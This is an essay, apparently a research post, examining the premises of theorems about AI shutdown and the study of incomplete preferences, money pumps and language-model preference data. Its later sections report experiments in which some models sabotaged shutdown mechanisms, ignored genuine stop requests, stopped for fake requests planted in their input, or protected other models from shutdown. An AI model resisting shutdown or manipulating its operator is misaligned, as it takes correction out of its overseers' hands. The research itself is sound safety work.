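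One of Wentworth's examples comes from group theory. It concerns a continuous function that combines several numbers into one, rises whenever any of them rises, and doesn't depend on their order. According to Wentworth, some transformation turns such a function into addition. For example, logarithms do this for the multiplication of positive numbers, because log(xyz) = log x + log y + log z. Wentworth says that we can still write the function as addition of vectors if we drop the requirement that it be increasing. That would make the theorem less specialised than it looks, since few functions are both continuous and increasing.

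His other main example is the utility theorem that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, continuity and independence, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Critics object that nobody has preferences over every possible state of the universe. Wentworth replies that Completeness "is really just there to keep the math clean". He thinks that if an agent has no utility function over some group of states, others can exploit it using only those states, or it will waste resources on its own. He adds that not every objection to such theorems makes this mistake.

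If he is right about Completeness, dropping it is a poor way to avoid the conclusions of the shutdown theorems, because the agent's preferential gaps would leave it worse off.

### Who has to prove the weaker theorem

A commenter objected that critics usually dispute whether the weaker theorem keeps the central idea. They have often heard of the weaker version and don't believe it. Anyone can look up a proof of the strong version, but the commenter had seen only "hand-waving" for the weaker one.

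The same commenter pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about representing preferences and implies nothing about exploitation. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* extends this point to the other theorems that people cite for this purpose, none of which states that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. So relaxing Completeness can't preserve the conclusion about exploitation, because the theorem never included it.

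In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell later tried to supply the missing argument. Their agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, which is the same pattern as l2, l1 and s. They treat the agent as a group of subagents that must agree to any swap. If the agent has mushroom and is offered anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy, it may refuse the first swap and never get the pepperoni. The subagents can do better by contracting to accept some swaps they would otherwise refuse, and Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts tend to complete the agent's preferences.

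This is the kind of argument the commenter wanted, but it has its own premises, including a generous assumption about which contracts the subagents can make. An agent that plans to accept both swaps also gets the pepperoni, without forming any preference about anchovy.

A mathematician in the discussion of Wentworth's post pointed out that the group-theory example omits a premise the theorem needs. The function must also be associative, meaning that it doesn't matter how we group the inputs. The average of two numbers is continuous, rises with either number, and doesn't depend on their order, but it isn't associative. Because the average of x and x is x, a transformation g that turned averaging into addition would have to satisfy g(x) = g(x) + g(x), which makes g zero everywhere. The mathematician added that if the function is increasing and has the properties of a group, including associativity,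 we no longer need to assume that order doesn't matter.

In the mathematician's experience, when a premise looks inessential, sometimes the same proof works without it, sometimes the more general result is true but needs a new technique, and sometimes the more general result is false. It is hard to tell which without trying to prove the more general result.

### Weakening one premise at a time

We can investigate this dispute by replacing each premise in turn with a weaker one, then either proving the theorem again or finding a counterexample. Each time, we record how much of the conclusion remains.

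The transitivity premise in the example with three trajectories can be weakened. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) uses the term semi-transitivity for a condition that covers only chains combining a strict preference with indifference. If the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z. It must also prefer X to Z if it is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z.

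The contradiction still follows after this change. Completeness and neutrality make the agent indifferent between s and l1. It prefers l2 to l1, so by semi-transitivity it prefers l2 to s, which violates neutrality.

The contradiction disappears if we weaken the premise differently and require only that strict preferences are transitive. The agent that is indifferent between s and each long trajectory has only one strict preference, so it satisfies this condition.

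People usually defend Transitivity by arguing that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, somebody can charge it a little for each swap until it is back where it started with less money. Another commenter on Wentworth's post found this argument persuasive but conceded that it supports only the transitivity of strict preference. That version is too weak for the theorem, so a defender of Transitivity needs a different argument.

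### Many utility functions instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether Completeness is an appropriate assumption (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and found Completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. The commenter who criticised Wentworth cited this paper in support.

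To see what happens without Completeness, suppose there are finitely many prizes and keep the other three premises. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Continuity here means that if the agent prefers every mixture of Y with some chance of X to Z, it weakly prefers Y itself to Z. The proof then runs as follows:

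1. Describe the difference between X and Y as the shift in probabilities that turns Y into X. By independence, only the direction of the shift matters, because whatever the two lotteries share cancels out.
2. Collect all the shifts that the agent accepts, meaning those that lead to a lottery it weakly prefers. By Transitivity and independence, if it accepts two shifts, it accepts their sum. The accepted shifts therefore form a cone.
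3. By continuity, the cone includes its own boundary.
4. Any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each containing every shift on one side of a flat boundary. For each half-space there is a utility function whose expected value falls under exactly the shifts outside it.
5. So the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every one of these utility functions gives X at least as high an expected value as Y.

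If the agent's preferences were also complete, it would accept each shift or its reverse. The cone would then fill at least a half-space, and one utility function would be enough to represent the preferences.

Two utility functions can represent the agent with preferential gaps:

| | s | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both functions rank l2 above l1, so the agent prefers l2. But u ranks s below both long trajectories and v ranks it above both, so the agent has a gap in both comparisons. The representation also determines preferences between lotteries. An even chance of s and l2 has an expected utility of 1 under u and 2.5 under v, while l1 has 1 under both. The agent therefore prefers this lottery to l1, although it has no preference between s and l1.

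Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives X a higher value than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. The sum of u and v is such a function, with values of 3 for s, 2 for l1 and 4 for l2. But such a function can also rank one option above another when the agent has no preference between them. The sum ranks l2 above s in this way, so an agent that maximised it would have a motive to avoid early shutdown.

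### Dropping one premise affects the others

Even specialists have found it hard to get these weaker theorems right. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. He repaired it by strengthening the continuity premise or by assuming that finitely many linear functions define the preferences. *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* followed in 2019. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) worked on a different theorem about preferences. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, they acknowledged that an earlier paper had stated independence too weakly in one result and continuity too weakly in another. These errors support the commenter's demand for a proof.

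McCarthy and colleagues proved that with uncountably many prizes, some preferences satisfy all three remaining premises but no set of utility functions represents them. A stronger continuity condition can rule out such cases. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes a theory where agents also have to judge how likely events are. Recovering the full result without Completeness in that theory also requires a stronger version of another premise, that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs.

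Even if we drop Completeness as a premise, the remaining premises can still imply it. Another common continuity premise, the Archimedean condition, requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X to Y after we replace a small enough part of X with something else. This follows from the ordinary form of continuity when preferences are complete, but it need not follow when they are incomplete. For example, the agent above prefers an even chance of s and l2 to l1, but if the chance of s rises even slightly above one half, the expected utility under u falls below 1 and the agent no longer has that preference.

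Galaabaatar and colleagues credit Dubra with proving in 2011 that if an agent has at least one strict preference and satisfies transitivity, independence and both continuity conditions, its preferences must be complete. They show that the result holds without independence. Someone who rejects completeness must therefore also reject transitivity, one of the continuity conditions, or the assumption that the agent has a strict preference.

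| Change to the premises | What remains |
|---|---|
| None | one utility function ranks all lotteries |
| Drop Completeness, with finitely many prizes | a set of utility functions that must all agree |
| Drop Completeness, with uncountably many prizes | sometimes no such set |
| Drop Completeness but add the Archimedean condition | one utility function again |
| Drop independence | a complete ranking that need not follow expected utility |

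Independence is therefore the premise behind expected values, while Completeness reduces the utility functions to one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a looser representation without Transitivity or continuity, provided that Independence holds.

A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought Aumann's theory supported Wentworth, since it loses only the uniqueness of the utility function. How much that loss matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to calculate with expected values can still do so. But the loss matters to a designer who wants an agent to be neutral about shutdown, because having several utility functions instead of one makes that neutrality possible.

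### When a premise is only nearly true

Real agents may satisfy a premise only approximately, and sometimes the conclusion then holds approximately too. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and is almost neutral about when it shuts down, so that its utility for s is within 0.1 of its utility for l1 and for l2. Its utilities for l1 and l2 can then differ by at most 0.2. The premises no longer strictly contradict each other, but the agent can have only a weak preference for finding a fifth fact.

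A favourable result can also survive approximation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent with Nayebi's ranked objectives accepts correction if it learns and plans perfectly. If it makes small errors in learning and planning, the probability that it violates the safety conditions still has an upper limit. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the size of the errors.

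With the Löbian obstacle, a small change to the premises can remove the conclusion. The proof of Löb's theorem works for any system that has the three facts about provability and can construct the self-referential sentence, so it still works if we weaken ordinary arithmetic to such a system. But as Armstrong observed, Löb's theorem no longer applies if the agent needs only high probability instead of proof.

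### What the agent theorems need

The theorem about inferring values has a much stronger premise than its proof requires. It allows any planner, but the proof uses only the one that returns the person's behaviour whatever the rewards are. Banning planners whose output doesn't depend on the rewards would not avoid the result, because a planner can pass that test and still fit any reward function we choose. It returns the person's behaviour for that reward function and something else for every other. To learn much about the person's goals, we need a tighter restriction on planners or a reason, such as simplicity, to prefer some planners to others.

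Researchers have had more success weakening the premises of another theorem about agents. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions tends to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem assumed that agents act optimally. A later theorem extended it to a wider class of decision rules, and in 2023 Krakovna and Kramar gave a related argument about goals that agents learn in training. These extensions answer the objection that no real agent is optimal. But they still describe what is typical across many possible goals, so they don't show what a particular agent will do.

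If we drop Completeness but keep independence, the agent in the shutdown problem has a set of utility functions and may still give something up to block its button. In Thornley's choice between leaving the button alone (Leave) and giving something up to block it (Block), let each utility function add its own amount c to the value of an early shutdown. Leave is then worth 1.2 + 0.9c and Block 1.8 + 0.1c, so Leave is better only if c is above 0.75. If the set includes values of c both above and below 0.75, the agent has a preferential gap between Leave and Block.

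The agents in Thornley's later work avoid this by ignoring how likely each trajectory length is, but they violate independence. Suppose such an agent gives short and long trajectories equal weight. Lottery A offers an even chance of a short trajectory worth 0 or a long one worth 4, and lottery B offers an even chance of a short one worth 1 or a long one worth 2. The agent scores A at 2 and B at 1.5, so it prefers A. If each lottery is mixed equally with a long trajectory worth 0, the scores become about 0.67 and 0.83, so the agent prefers the mixture containing B. A designer who wants this behaviour therefore has to give up independence as well as Completeness.

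### Premises that nobody wrote down

Weakening the premises shows which ones a proof depends on, but not which are false. In the example with three trajectories, the proof needs all four premises, so this method can't tell us which one to reject. It also can't test a premise that nobody has noticed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs the independence premise, but they never stated it, as Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. They grouped together all the lotteries that an agent is indifferent between, and then mixed these groups instead of the individual lotteries. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, this treats an even chance of tea or a holiday as equivalent to an even chance of coffee or a holiday. Independence requires this equivalence, and their notation guarantees it without a stated premise. The omission caused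 great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud explained it in 1952. Norman Dalkey had explained it in 1949, but few people noticed.

Computer-checked proofs can help find missing premises. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes the definitions, premises and proof in a formal language, and software checks each step. To mix groups of lotteries in Lean, the user would have to prove that the resulting group doesn't depend on which lottery they pick from each group. Trying to prove this would have revealed the missing premise.

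Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean. The result isn't usually called an impossibility theorem, but it implies that no agent can satisfy all the premises without ranking lotteries by expected utility. Li states completeness, transitivity and continuity explicitly, and splits independence into one condition for strict preference and another for indifference. Li also marks assumptions that a proof doesn't use. For instance, the proof that strict preference is transitive doesn't need a way to decide whether two prizes are the same.

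Formalising a theorem can also lead to a proof of a more general one. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), an automated system checked a theory about ordinary finite-dimensional space and proved most of the results for a much wider class of spaces.

But a list of premises is only as informative as the definitions behind it. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports Lean proofs of five results, including one about planning, but lists several standard mathematical facts that it takes as axioms. Lean checks the reasoning from those axioms, but not the axioms themselves. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) likewise distinguishes proving a formal statement, which Lean can check automatically, from writing a statement that captures the theorem's intended meaning.

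Li's definition of preference contains an implicit assumption, although Li writes that formal verification eliminates such assumptions. Li defines preference as a relation between two lotteries, without reference to the other available options. This builds in Option Set Independence, which therefore doesn't appear among the axioms.

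## Whether the premises describe agents, bind them or specify them

Even a complete and precise list of premises leaves open what kind of claim each one makes. Thornley's three branches of decision theory suggest three ways to read the same axiom, and each reading requires a different reason for dropping it.

| Reading of Completeness | The claim | A reason to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | this agent has no preferential gaps | evidence that it has one |
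| Normative | a rational agent has no preferential gaps | an argument that having one involves no mistake |
| Constructive | the agent we build will have no preferential gaps | a design with gaps that serves our purposes better |

A reason to accept or reject a premise under one reading may be irrelevant under another. Finding somebody with preferential gaps doesn't show that gaps are rational, just as somebody's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. An argument that gaps are irrational also doesn't show that nobody has them. A designer may not mind if philosophers call her agent irrational, as long as it does its job and lets people shut it down.

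The choice of reading also affects what the shutdown example proves. If rationality requires Completeness and Transitivity, it follows that a useful, neutral agent is irrational, but not that nobody can build one. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the agents people build will be rational in this sense. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that people often move between these claims. Outside AI safety, arguments for an axiom usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy it, whereas in AI safety they usually conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

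### Sixty dollars for the same job

The best-known arguments for these axioms are money pumps, which try to show that an agent who violates an axiom would pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Two other jobs are possible:

- A: full professor at $5,000
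- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500. But the academic prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 to replace A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. The academic now has the original offer and is $60 poorer.

This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. An academic who knew about all three swaps would see that accepting B leads to paying for A. Since C is better than A, they would stop after the first swap.

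Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean announces that the academic can pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If they refuse, he will offer to swap A for B, and accepting would also end the meeting. If they refuse that too, he will offer to swap A for C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A, so refusing B means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and they would rather pay $20 to keep A. So they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost them over $1,000,000.

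This argument is against cyclic preferences, which the intransitive agent in the shutdown example doesn't have. It prefers l2 to l1 and is indifferent between s and each of them. Gustafsson uses gambles to extend the argument. Suppose somebody draws a ball from an urn that holds unequal numbers of red, white and blue balls.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | l2 | l1 | s |
| Gamble 2 | l1 | s | l2 |
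| Gamble 3 | s | l2 | l1 |

Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if the first is at least as good for every colour and better for at least one. Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the ball is red, and the agent is indifferent between them if it is white or blue. So the agent prefers gamble 1. In the same way, it prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of the blue balls, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of the white ones. These preferences form a cycle, which the dean can exploit.

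This argument doesn't work for the agent with preferential gaps. That agent doesn't consider s at least as good as l1 or l2, so the rule about gambles doesn't apply. The two agents can have different strict preferences between gambles even though they have the same strict preferences between trajectories.

### Why Completeness needs a stronger argument

A preference leads an agent to make a trade, but a preferential gap leaves the agent free to accept or refuse it. Suppose you work as an accountant and somebody offers you a job in the circus instead. After you accept, they offer you the accountancy job again for a dollar less. If you have a preferential gap in both comparisons, you may accept both offers and end up in your first job with lower pay, but you may also refuse either one.

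Gustafsson's argument for Completeness tries to close this escape with four offers, which you know about in advance. Accepting any of the first three ends the series:

1. accountancy with a $1 pay cut
2. accountancy with a $2 pay cut
3. the circus at full pay
4. the circus with a $1 pay cut, or else accountancy at full pay

At the fourth offer, you might choose either job. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you in the circus on lower pay, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to the circus on full pay. Gustafsson concludes that you should accept the third offer. At the second offer, you are then choosing between accountancy with a $2 cut and the circus, and might again choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost you $2 instead of $1, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to accountancy with a $1 cut. So you should accept the $1 cut, although you could have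 kept full pay by refusing every offer.

Two of these steps rely on a principle of precaution. Under this principle, you should avoid a later choice that might leave you worse off and can't leave you better off. One critic found this unconvincing because the later choice is under your control. You can refuse the pay cuts and the circus, and never act against your preferences.

Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option if you have already turned down something you prefer to it. Once you have refused the circus at full pay, the policy forbids you to accept it for a dollar less. You can therefore predict that you will end up with accountancy at full pay, which is a good reason to refuse the earlier cuts.

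Gustafsson rejects this way out. On his view, only the options you still have should guide your choice, not the ones you turned down. The argument for Completeness depends on whether it can be rational to let past refusals affect present choices. The argument against cycles also assumes that past options should not affect present choices, but it doesn't need the principle of precaution.

Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity use Completeness as a premise. Without it, he still has an argument against cycles, but not against every violation of Transitivity. Giving up Completeness therefore weakens the case for Transitivity, which is another premise of the shutdown theorems.

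Researchers also disagree about what preferential gaps mean for rational choice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) examines arguments that use a slight change to one option to show that preferences can be incomplete. It finds that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely. This is reasonable for a claim about what rationality requires. But a designer needs to know how often her agent will meet someone like the dean and how much it would lose, and so does anyone predicting that exploitation will drive agents to complete their preferences.

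### The dispute over coherence theorems

People in AI safety had discussed coherence arguments for about fifteen years when Thornley published *There are no coherence theorems* in February 2023. He found no theorem that links exploitation to expected utility. He also argued that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

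One reply was a proposed proof of the missing theorem. Its writer claimed that an agent with a preferential gap between two goods would have no reason to object to swapping them in either direction, so the writer could choose whichever swaps helped complete a money pump. This works only against an agent that accepts every swap it has no preference about. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has a reason to refuse a swap if it has already turned down something better than what it would get.

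A more serious reply was that the policy amounts to acquiring complete preferences. If an agent always chooses the circus over accountancy with a pay cut, decision theorists can describe it as preferring the circus, whatever happens inside the agent. This is partly right, but the agent behaves this way only after turning down accountancy at full pay. Without that history, it still has a gap between the two options. Designers may nevertheless care about how the agent behaves after such a history. Suppose a neutral agent turns down l2 and must then choose between early shutdown (s) and l1. Since it prefers l2 to l1, the policy forbids l1, so its past choice makes it always choose s, which looks like a preference about its shutdown button.

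Thornley also suspects that there are no successful money pumps for Transitivity. Somebody replied in the discussion that an agent who pays to avoid further offers, as the academic does, is close enough to being exploited. This seems right for prediction or design, because the academic has lost the $20 whether or not the argument counts as a theorem.

Money pumps give a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences and a weaker one to avoid incomplete preferences. Neither reason shows what preferences a machine will have after training. Training might favour agents that lose less money, but someone would have to show that the agents faced such losses during training and that completing their preferences was the easiest way to avoid them.

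### When people see the conflict

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people accept an axiom once they understand it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested independence, using a problem from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

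Slovic and Tversky let people choose, gave them an argument against their choice, and asked them to reconsider. Violations remained common even after people had read the case for the axiom. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money at stake, and then had them choose between lotteries. When people made a choice that conflicted with an axiom they had selected, the researchers pointed this out and let them revise. Many changed their choices to fit the axiom, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

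The order may matter, since someone who has just endorsed a rule has a reason to be consistent with it. These results are some evidence about what rationality requires if people's considered judgements count. But neither experiment tested Completeness, so neither shows whether people would give up a preferential gap after hearing Gustafsson's argument.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choices under uncertainty in which signs of incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. Existing theories usually relax either Completeness or Transitivity and keep the other. If people violate both, an economist who drops only Completeness may still describe them falsely. However, the data are about how people choose and don't show which axiom they would defend on reflection.

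### Preferences that fit a single ranking

The largest body of descriptive evidence about artificial agents comes from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, and tested whether these utilities predicted other choices.

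Larger models' preferences fitted a single ranking better. The probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also favoured one option more consistently, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as a form of emerging completeness.

But consistency is a poor measure of Completeness. An agent that is indifferent between two options satisfies Completeness without favouring either, and the instructions left no way to report a preferential gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of preference data in general. If people or machines must always choose, the data don't show which options they can't compare, and a fully rational chooser may look less than fully rational. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences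 of Language Models* (2026) has a similar weakness. It measures only the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that tossed a coin every time would get a perfect score.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They interpreted the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and found that their utilities predicted choices better when they treated such answers as an even split. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers if it included $3,000 but not $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers could have tested for this by offering $3,010. An indifferent model would then choose the money, while a model with a gap might still answer "A" in both orders.

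Later work has found a similar fit in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these utilities and what the models do. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when their largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

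### Several rankings at once

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the single ranking more strictly. If a model has one ranking plus independent random noise, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it must choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

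Researchers tested seven models with public weights on four tasks, including moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with independent noise could explain these violations of transitivity, even after the researchers separated the results by wording and order. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

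This is consistent with the high accuracy of single rankings, because a ranking can predict most majority choices while missing a pattern in the rest. Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values. It took almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, even though that question has a correct answer. Some of the variety may come from different ways of guessing.

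The test could help detect the agent that designers want. Suppose a model uses the earlier utility function u half the time and v the other half. It always chooses l2 over l1 and chooses l1 over s half the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose l2 over s every time. But it chooses l2 over s only half the time. This neutral agent therefore fails the test, and a researcher who attributed the failure to noise would miss the property that makes it neutral.

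Numerical answers raise further doubts about single utility functions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should make them indifferent to exchanging the two. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way. But these were judgements about somebody else, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

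### Do models resist shutdown?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own values had changed, but did not conclude from this that the models actively resist such changes. Other researchers have tested what models do when somebody tries to stop them.

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, the model received a message that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked at once, without even a brief look around first. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

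| What the instructions included | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| a warning that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| the same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the model was unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the experiment was poor evidence for a drive to survive. In the version with an advance warning, the model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89% of the failures. One of Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to complete the task. Palisade had found that clearer instructions didn't completely eliminate resistance, and Google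 DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

A commenter on the post thought this explanation missed the point, because an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what theorists had predicted for almost any goal. Another participant distinguished between avoiding shutdown to complete a user's task and avoiding it because of a goal acquired in training. The problem is much easier to manage if a user can set the goal and say that shutdown takes priority. The first commenter expected such fixes to stop working as developers trained models for longer tasks.

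Thornley's First Theorem requires only that an agent prefer staying on, not that it have a survival drive, and a set of unfinished maths problems can give an agent that preference. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's general picture. But clear instructions also had an effect, which supports Thorstad's view that an agent can care about a task and still stop when asked.

Another dispute concerns prompts that stress the importance of a goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when a Google DeepMind team removed such language. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other models from shutdown, and Dawn Song, a member of that team, told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language.

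### A request the agent can check

A model may also keep working because it doubts that a shutdown request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) separated this doubt from other causes by giving agents a tool to check whether a request came from the operator. The study inserted a request to stop into recorded programming work and recorded what the agent did next. Its 63,000 trials covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions for it.

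The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The next table gives rates on Terminal-Bench 2. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake request to stop in data that the agent read while working, so an agent that stopped made a mistake.

| Model | Failed to comply, with the checking tool | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
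|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the tool, obedience can be a weakness. Gemini usually stopped for genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests, but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could use the tool to check, it complied with every genuine request.

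Doubt doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the request. The agents often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. In 18.5% of the failures in those sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing, which looks like a slip.

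Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models gave the developers' sessions an average score of 0.79 for looking like an evaluation, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the two sets of programming tasks. Real use scored 0.81, so the developers' sessions looked about as natural.

### Facts about a premise that designers can change

If larger models have more complete preferences, Completeness describes them better. But a designer doesn't therefore have to accept it, because the finding concerns models that nobody had trained to have gaps in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues themselves changed a model's preferences by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new scenarios as well. Cullen and colleagues also used training to change how models choose between trajectories.

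Descriptive evidence can still show that a design is difficult. If ordinary training pushes models towards complete preferences, a designer who wants gaps in a model's preferences has to work against it, and later training might undo her work. Another survey of models without gaps would teach her less than training a model to have them, continuing to train it on long tasks, and measuring whether the gaps remain. If the gaps disappeared whatever she tried, she would have a good reason to look for a different premise to give up, even if gaps were perfectly rational.

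Shutdown tests can help her judge how much she needs the gaps. Biyani and colleagues found that several models almost always stop when they get a request they can check. This strengthens the case for keeping Completeness and relying on agents to respect requests, at least for the kind of programming work tested. But the agents' tasks came from the prompt, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

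They also measured only what happens after a request arrives, but Thornley's theorems are about attempts to influence whether it arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. To test for this, Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when somebody sends the request.

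## How often theorists give reasons for their choice

Nobody seems to have systematically studied how often theorists say why they reject one premise and keep the others. The closest work consists of polls about what a single theorem means and a survey that collects many theorems.

The polls concern Bell's theorem. Experiments have found correlations beyond the limit it sets for local causes, so at least one premise is false. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger asked 33 people at a conference what these experiments show, and allowed more than one answer. In *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013), 64% chose "local realism is untenable" and 52% chose "unperformed measurements have no results". For *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013), Norsen and Nelson put the same question to 76 people at another conference. 74% chose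 "some notion of nonlocality" and only 3% chose the answer about unperformed measurements.

Norsen and Nelson thought the results mainly reflected whom the organisers had invited. They were surprised that specialists still disagree about which assumptions the theorem needs. Physicists in general may know less, since most respondents in *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics* (2016) thought the experiments rule out all hidden variables, when they rule out only local ones. None of these polls asked people for their reasons.

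The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) has 44 entries in its main table, with eight marked as wholly or partly unproved and five as proved without full rigour. It sorts them by the cause of the impossibility: the limits of deduction, the limits of learning from examples, causes that data can't tell apart, conflicts between aims, or a lack of computing power. It doesn't record which premise anyone gave up. Many entries are named after a target, such as "unverifiability" for Löb's theorem, which encourages readers to think that the proof refutes that target.

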